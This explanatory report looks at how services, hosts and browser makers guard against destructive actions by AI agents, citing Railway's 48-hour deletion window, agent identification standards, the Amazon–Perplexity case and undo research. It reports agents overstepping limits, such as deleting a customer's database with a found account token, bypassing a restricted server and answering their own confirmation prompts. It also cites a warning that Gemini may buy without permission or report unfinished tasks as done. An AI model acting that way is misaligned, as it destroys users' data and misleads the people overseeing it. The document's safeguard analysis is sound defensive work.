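Signatures also work poorly for deletions. The minimum signature covers the service's address but not the body of the request. Railway's API receives its operations at one address, and the body specifies whether to list volumes or delete one, so the same signature would be valid for either. Agents can sign the body too, but the draft doesn't require it because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

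Programming agents raise a further problem because they run on customers' computers. If Cursor's maker put its private key there, any customer could copy the key and sign anything with it. If the maker kept the key on its own servers, the harness would have to request a signature from those servers for every curl command the model ran.

Finally, a service can guess from behaviour whether a caller is an agent or a person. Abdelwahab writes that agents move faster than people and take more turns. But scripts are fast too, and a single deletion request gives the service almost no behaviour to judge.

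| Sign | Who vouches for it | What it would have told Railway in April |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own name | Only the sender | Probably that curl sent the request, as many scripts do |
| Agent login | The service's login system, after the user consents | Nothing, because the agent used an older token |
| Signed request | Whoever controls the address that publishes the key | The builder's address, if the harness had signed the request |
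| Behaviour | Nobody | Very little |

Standards for agent logins are unsettled. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and drafts expire after six months. Dissanayaka and Senarath's expired on 26 February 2026. McGuinness (2026) found that existing systems have no consistent way to record that an agent is acting for a person, and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes one. An IETF working group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a set of recommended practices, and has since replaced it with a newer draft. In July, IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) proposed combining several of the OAuth extensions. A host can build its own agent login today, but agent builders might then have to support a different one for each host.

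Web Bot Auth is further along. According to the IETF's history page for the draft, the working group approved the current version on 1 September 2026. Some companies already send signatures in an older format. Neither approach was a finished standard by late 2026, and signing would remain voluntary even if Web Bot Auth became one.

### Three ways to handle agents

A service can protect every caller alike, give agents their own interface, or apply stricter rules to callers it identifies as agents.

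| Design | Does the service need to identify agents? | How an agent can escape it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect every caller alike | No | By also completing the final purge, if its token allows that | Everyone's deletions take longer to become final |
| Separate interface for agents | No, if agents have no other way in | By using a token or command meant for people or scripts | Building and maintaining the interface |
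| Stricter rules for identified agents | Yes | By not identifying itself | Identity checks, and slower work for honest agents |

Railway's 48-hour window uses the first design. Railway justified the change on the grounds that agents lack a person's hesitation before a bad command, but it applied the window to every API deletion, so it did not have to wait for a standard for identifying agents.

Railway's MCP server uses the second. In *Better Rails for Agents*, Railway's Cody De Arkland explains that his team first planned a separate service with its own databases, but found themselves rebuilding the logins, permissions and encryption that Railway already had. They put the server inside Railway's main system instead. A smaller company without a well-organised backend to reuse would find the project harder. Other companies publish filtered views of one API, so that each audience can reach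 only some of it. Sechrist recommends using these views to restrict agents in *Rethinking API Access in the Age of AI Agents*, which appears on the blog of a company that sells software for creating such views.

The third design gives builders a reason to hide that their callers are agents, if identified agents must wait for a person's approval and other callers need not. The check then slows the agents of careful builders who identify them and misses those of careless builders, which need it most. The service can prevent this by treating unidentified callers at least as strictly as identified agents, but that amounts to applying the same safeguard to every caller.

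Exemptions avoid this incentive. A host could delay all deletions by default and let customers create a token for scripts that need to delete immediately, such as one that clears test databases every night. An agent could still find that token, as PocketOS's agent found Crane's token, so it should work only on test volumes.

### Whether an agent on Railway's server can "go rogue"

Abdelwahab argued that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" on Railway's MCP server, because Railway chose the server's tools in advance. This argument is strongest for an agent that connects to the server by OAuth and has no command line. At launch the server had seven tools, and none of them directly deleted a volume. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the agent's tokens are short-lived. PocketOS's agent used a long-lived token for the whole account.

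Even this agent may be able to delete a database. Its railway-agent tool passes a plain-language request to Railway's own AI agent, which prepares destructive changes for the user to review. Another tool, accept-deploy, applies prepared changes. Going by Railway's descriptions, an outside agent might request a database's removal through railway-agent and then apply it with accept-deploy. Railway's agent might refuse, and Railway marks accept-deploy as destructive so that the host can ask the user to confirm. But Railway promises a prompt only from hosts that follow these markings.

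The server has also changed since Abdelwahab made his claim. De Arkland kept the list of tools short because long lists fill the model's input and make it worse at choosing tools, and he planned to shorten it further. Railway's current documentation lists 18 tools. He also advertised "no tokens on disk", but by default the server now connects through Railway's command-line program and reuses that program's stored login.

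An agent that can run commands on the same computer could use that login without the server. The support thread by meirelon gives the command for deleting a volume, which includes a "--yes" option that presumably answers the confirmation question in advance. Railway also offers a local version of the server, whose remove_volume tool shows a preview and then requires "confirm: true", which the agent can supply itself.

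The older interface also remains open. meirelon sent volumeDelete requests directly to the API in August 2026, and Railway accepted them. In another thread, *Misleading "Invalid Token" Error in CLI / MCP Server*, a user mentions passing an active account token to an AI sandbox. The user apparently did this deliberately, so a better interface elsewhere would not by itself have changed that choice.

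Customers who want a safer token have few options. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has none. It recommended the MCP server, along with written instructions telling the agent to ask before destructive actions, though PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

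The claim is therefore too strong. The server limits what an agent can do through it, but it can't stop an agent that has another way in. Railway advises users to keep the server to non-critical environments where possible, which is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's assurance. The 48-hour window protects more because it also applies when an agent bypasses the server.

Railway could bring the claim closer to the truth by refusing deletions from long-lived tokens. Abdelwahab wants agents to use interfaces designed for them rather than "a raw API endpoint", but customers' deployment scripts also rely on that endpoint.

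### What a delayed deletion costs

A script that deletes a volume and then checks that it is gone will find it still listed for 48 hours, and may stop with an error or keep trying. Railway has not published how many customers' scripts its change disrupted, so the best evidence of the confusion is meirelon's experience.

meirelon, who kept deleting a volume that was already queued for destruction, had moved a database to another region and deleted the old service. That left the volume attached to nothing, and it disappeared from Railway's dashboard, which shows each volume on its service's card. When deletions through the command-line program and the API seemed to fail, meirelon attached the volume to a new service and deleted it again, then twice deleted a service with the volume attached, and finally reported a fault. After Railway's reply, meirelon agreed that the deletions had worked.

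The mistake took up some of one person's time and one Railway support thread, and a clearer response would have prevented it. meirelon suggested replacing "deleted" with "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", and estimated that this would have ended the investigation at the first attempt. Clear wording matters more when the caller is an agent. An agent that reacted as meirelon did would delete services to finish a job that was already done, and each extra deletion could hit the wrong target. meirelon also noticed that the dashboard has no way to cancel the deletion of a detached volume, so an owner who misses Railway's email may not know that the deletion can be undone.

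Storage costs depend on how much data customers delete and how long the host keeps it. meirelon estimated that the 116 MB volume cost $0.02 a month, which implies a price of roughly $0.17 per gigabyte a month. At that rate, keeping a deleted 100 GB database for 48 hours costs a little over a dollar. A company whose tests create and delete 500 GB of volumes every day would always have about 1,000 GB awaiting deletion under a 48-hour window, at about $170 a month. With a 30-day window, it would have 15,000 GB, at about $2,550 a month. These are customer prices, so the host's own cost is probably lower. meirelon believed that billing continued during the wait, and the automated reply didn't address this.

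Some customers also have a legal duty to erase data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to act on a valid erasure request without undue delay, and normally to tell the person what they have done within a month. A 48-hour wait fits easily within that period, but a 30-day wait leaves almost no room. A host with a long wait therefore needs to offer a faster purge that agents cannot trigger.

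A waiting period doesn't delay the call itself, because the service answers at once and destroys the data later. Identity checks do add delay. Meunier and Major note that signing and checking each request takes computing time, and that a new agent's first request has to wait while the service fetches the agent's key. If the builder's key server fails, services can't verify that builder's agents once their stored copies of the key expire. A service that refused unverified agents would then reject all of that builder's agents, including those doing routine work.

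### Whether agents must identify themselves

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent name that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

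Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet browser did not disclose when an agent was shopping for a person, as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August.

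The appeals court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because of how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), said this conclusion was correct both legally and technically.

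The ruling doesn't settle whether agents must identify themselves. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They left their decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which the trial judge had narrowed by 1 December, but the judge let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

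Amazon argues that agents should disclose that they are agents because website owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" may enter, according to a petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). It also says that it has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Fenwick lawyers Melcher, Culp and Harned write in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that a platform that knows an agent is calling could pass its terms on to the human user, and may more readily accept agents that can show the user's consent.

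The argument against disclosure is that services will use it to shut agents out. The appeals court said that the ban on Perplexity "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since blocked Meta's agent from its store, and some large banks now refuse agents that sign in as their customers. A builder that expects to be blocked has good reason not to disclose its agent.

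In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, accepts that operators need legal power to keep out hostile traffic but expects them to claim more of it than they need. He also warns that if websites enforce access rules by contract, ordinary users could break those rules without knowing.

The conflict is sharpest where an agent threatens the service's income. An agent that goes straight to a product may bypass Amazon's advertisements, whereas Railway gains customers through agents and has little reason to block them. A host like Railway could reward agents for identifying themselves, for instance with a longer recovery window and a fuller preview of each deletion.

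## Services that were never built for machine users

Railway could add a waiting period because its engineers were willing to change the service. Many services that an agent reaches through a browser have nobody to make such a change. A guesthouse may take bookings through a form that a contractor wrote years ago, and a tax office may change its portal only when it replaces the whole system. These services have protections against mistakes, but their designers built them for human users.

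### Protections that depend on a person

An "Are you sure?" dialog gives a person a moment to notice which record is open and worry about losing it. An agent that has already decided to delete the record can click OK, as whartung predicted for a confirmation in Railway's API.

Slow pages also limit the damage from human mistakes, but that protection doesn't carry over to agents. Suppose an old internal tool takes 15 seconds to delete each customer record. An employee working from the wrong list might notice after five minutes, with 20 records deleted. An agent with the same list could delete 1,920 records in eight hours overnight. The page is equally slow for both, so most of the protection came from the employee's attention.

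CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep programs out, check for a person only when someone solves one. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* had to solve several challenges by hand to sign in to an Apple website, and the agent then worked in the signed-in account.

The law has a similar gap. Melcher and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote the rules on online contracts, payments and consumer protection for people making deliberate choices.

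### Cancelling a booking in the browser

Suppose a user has two bookings at the guesthouse, one in June and one in July, and asks an agent to cancel the July one. The site has no API, and it immediately offers cancelled rooms to other guests.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how the task would run in a browser on OpenAI's computers. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it opens a new site. The user signs in through a separate form that keeps the password from the model, and the site stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. Suppose ChatGPT opens the June booking by mistake. OpenAI designed it to ask for confirmation in the chat before actions that could be hard to reverse, so it should ask here. If the user approves, the agent clicks "Cancel booking", the site displays its own warning, and the agent clicks OK. The guesthouse's server receives the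 same request a guest's click would have sent.

The agent's question is the check most likely to catch this mistake, if the model identifies the click as consequential and includes the June dates in the question.

The browser can also enforce rules in fixed code, whatever the model decides. According to 9to5Google, Chrome requires confirmation before Google's agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. A guesthouse's site is unlikely to be on that list. For payments and messages, the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker commitment because the model has to recognise when to pause.

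Payment cards help with some purchases, since the issuer can refuse a charge above a limit and the cardholder can dispute one afterwards. But a cancellation may involve no charge, and limits are imprecise even for shopping. AARP reports that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs in February 2025. A card limit low enough to stop that would also stop an ordinary weekly grocery shop.

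The last check is the account's permissions. A company can confine its agents to approved sites or give them a read-only database account. But the guesthouse has only one kind of account, which can do everything a guest can do, so the user can restrict the agent only by not signing it in.

The makers of browser agents treat the same steps differently:

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Gemini auto browse in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
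|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sites | Asks before each new site by default | Picks sites itself after the user approves a plan | Depends on the approval mode; administrators can limit sites |
| Paying | Asks for confirmation in the chat | May ask the user to finish the payment | Prohibited in every mode |
| Cancelling a booking | Asks if the action could be hard to reverse | Aims to ask before submitting a form or changing the user's data | Asks in manual mode, runs a safety review in automatic mode, and has no check if the user skips approvals |

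Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions regardless of the user's settings, but it does not list cancellations. A cancellation that forfeits a deposit may or may not count as a financial transaction. Anthropic warns that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in the mode that skips approvals, so the prohibitions there probably depend on the model's training and instructions.

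Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini may buy something without permission or report that a task is done when it isn't.

### What the user needs to see before saying yes

A confirmation protects the user only if it describes the action correctly, and an agent builder has to work out that description from someone else's web page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) explains that an attacker can change the label an agent reads on a button without changing what a person would see. It proposes reading the form itself just before the click, including the address that will receive the data and the value in each field.

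Those values may still mean little to a user. The guesthouse's form might contain only a booking number and the code "action=2". The agent builder would have to match the number to the June dates elsewhere on the page, and could not tell from the form whether the guesthouse can reinstate a booking.

Pages can also add things the user never asked for, such as pre-ticked travel insurance. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, a guard that runs between the agent and the site. Veer compares what a click would do, given the options currently selected, with what the user authorised. If the click would include anything extra, Veer changes the page before the click and then verifies the result. It works only with what the browser can display, so it can't detect a charge that the site adds on its own servers.

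Simpler methods rely on guesswork. *WebOperator* (2025) uses a short list of rules to decide whether a click could be destructive. It assumes that nothing is destructive if the user is not signed in, and that only buttons can be destructive, except those with harmless labels such as "search" or "back". The first rule would miss a cancellation at a guesthouse that lets guests cancel through an emailed link without signing in. The second would miss any cancel control that is a plain link.

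OpenAI's guide for developers has a more careful approach for those who know the site in advance. One of OpenAI's sample programs approves a click, then checks it again immediately before carrying it out, because the page may have changed. In another, the agent fills in a visitor badge, and the code accepts only the name Mira and the one button that creates the badge. The program then reads the page to confirm the result instead of relying on the model's answer. The guide also counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, since a site may collect the text before anyone presses a button. An agent that visits thousands of unfamiliar sites can't have code this specific for each one.

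### Wrappers that others can add

Someone other than the service's owner can put a layer of software around an unchanged service. Four kinds are common:

| Wrapper | What it covers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that filters requests | Requests that its author has written rules for | A permitted request with the wrong target; a request sent by another route |
| Copy taken before a change | Files and databases that the deployer can read and write | Records that another company holds |
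| Compensating action afterwards | Bookings, settings and purchases that the service allows someone to cancel | Fees, rooms that another guest has taken, anything a stranger has read |
| Delayed outbox | Emails, posts and payments that can wait | A wrong message that nobody reviews during the delay |

*Rogue Agents*, a post by the messaging software company Twilio, describes a gateway for an agent that sends text messages. The gateway takes the user's identity from a field that the model can't alter, looks up the phone number in the company's own database, and limits how many messages the agent can send. This suits an internal system, where the deployer knows which requests are legitimate. For the guesthouse, the gateway's author would have to work out which fields cancel a booking, and repeat that work whenever the site changed.

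Copies work well for data that the deployer controls. The L3M harness saves a file's old contents before each write, and *Parallax* (2026) proposes the same for settings and database records. But restoring a copy can erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that a colleague edited after the agent did, and restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A merge that compared the copy, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's change when the edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

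Copies also covered few actions in one test. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, none involving an attack, and found that their approval policy would have interrupted the agent 1,904 times. Letting the agent proceed whenever it could first save a private copy of a file removed one of those interruptions. The replay allowed copies only for additions to files, so a system that also copied databases might avoid more interruptions.

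### Compensation and the delayed outbox

Compensating actions come from database research. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described the *saga*, a long job in which each step has a counter-step to counteract it. If step four fails, the system runs the counter-steps for steps three, two and one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) adds this method to existing agents through a log of their actions, without changing the agents' code. On complex tasks, it beat recovery by a language model by a factor of 1.5 to 8 or more, in both time and the amount of text processed. Faster recovery still requires a counter-step that the service accepts.

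*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with an outbox. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations go through at once because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and reports to the agent that the email is queued. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. The booking companies don't have to change their services. The developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines for each tool, including a label for how reversible the tool's effect is.

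The team tested this with a workflow that sent real emails. In 500 trials, a fault such as a failed tool or a timeout should have stopped the email.

| Method | Emails that went out anyway, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the wrong label on the email tool | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's result of zero but took 30 to 50 lines of code per tool. A wrong label matters most for services that were never built for agents, because the developer has to guess from outside whether an action is final.

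Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail at random while an agent handled 30 shop customers' requests. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly and checkpoints finished 53%, a difference well within chance, while six other methods finished 0% to 7%. These scores depend on both the agent's skill at the task and its ability to recover. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs each run that has a fault with an identical run that doesn't, to measure recovery on tasks the agent can otherwise do.

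All these trials start from a fault that the software can detect. If the agent misunderstands the user and every step succeeds, Atomix will still release the wrong email. Mohammadi and colleagues' system does not evaluate what an action means, though it lets a developer add a final check. *Cordon* (2026) holds irreversible effects until it can check the whole task, which would at least let one reviewer see all the pending messages. A builder could also hold every email for an hour, which would give the user time to notice a mistake, as Railway's 48-hour window does.

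An outbox can't hold a message if the task depends on the reply. An agent asking a guesthouse about a free room can't continue the task until its email is sent. A web form has the same problem when the agent needs the page that appears after it presses "Submit".

### Where rollback fails

Zhai and colleagues note that software can always roll back an agent's own record of a task, but that doing so without also restoring the outside world can cause a new mistake. An agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses ACRFence, which guards against this with a log of irreversible actions, but concludes that such systems still depend on the provider's rules for anything that has already reached an outside service.

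For browser agents, "recovery" often means returning to an earlier page, even if the action's effects remain. WebOperator goes back by opening new tabs, repeating its earlier steps and comparing each page with the one it stored. On phone-style interfaces, *PrecogUI* (2026) presses Back, Close or Home, and can reload a saved state if it is running in an emulator. Between 69.7% and 73.1% of the episodes that used these methods resumed successfully. But the tests included only reversible tasks, and the paper does not claim to restore a real device's state after an outside effect. If an agent cancels the June booking and then presses Back, it returns to the bookings page, but the booking is still cancelled.

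Closing a browser tab can irreversibly delete unsaved text. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons. Whether an agent destroys a half-written complaint by closing a government portal's tab may therefore depend on how the portal's developers built the text box and which browser the agent uses.

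Another failure can occur when a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email. Atomix has to release them one after the other. If the payment goes out and the email then fails permanently, no software on the agent's side can make them succeed or fail together. Mohammadi and colleagues write that only a protocol in the services themselves could do that.

There is also little research on undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed had any rollback mechanism.

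### Whether the duty should stay with the builder

The guesthouse example is a good argument for putting the duty on agent builders. The owner made no promise about machine users and may not know that any use the site. The builder chose to let its agent use sites like this one and sells the product partly on that ability. It can also protect its users on all such sites with one check, which in the earlier example of 500 small services cost far less than 500 separate fixes.

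So far, agent builders have made their agents ask users for confirmation but have not taken responsibility for losses the agents cause. Google tells users, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", and says this includes unexpected purchases. Builders can also remove a safeguard when they retire a product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI has since retired that agent. OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer, although it still pauses for confirmation.

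The case against guards in the browser is that a good one removes the site owner's reason to fix the site. If agents always catch the wrong cancellation, the guesthouse gets no complaints about it, and guests who book by hand still have no way to reverse one. Builders who make clicking work well enough may also delay a better arrangement. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, want websites to offer agents named operations with defined inputs and stated conditions. The guesthouse's cancellation operation would take a booking number and return the dates it had cancelled. They allow that someone other than the site's owner could maintain the operation as a script that drives the existing page. The script would make the agent's request clearer, but its author, like an outsider who writes an MCP server, couldn't add an undo.

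This objection is strongest for companies that have engineers and stand to lose customers. Some are already adapting without a legal duty to do so. Google's *The new era of browsing* announced a standard for purchases by agents that Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. A builder can add to the pressure by making its agent easier to use on better services. ChatGPT may already use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the whole task. An agent could likewise ask fewer questions on a site that guarantees a day to reverse a cancellation. Anthropic's flat ban on purchases gives shops no such incentive, because it treats a shop with free returns the same as one that refuses refunds.

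An owner who doesn't want to rebuild anything can block agents instead. OpenAI acknowledges that each website decides whether to admit its cloud browser, and advises users to open the page themselves if a site blocks it. The user then sees the warning dialog but loses the convenience of having the agent do the task.

Commercial pressure does little to make a tax office add safeguards, because it has no competitors and loses no users when an agent files the wrong figures. If its portal treats a submitted form as final, the last useful check is for a person to read the completed form before the agent sends it, and only the agent's builder can make the agent wait for that review.
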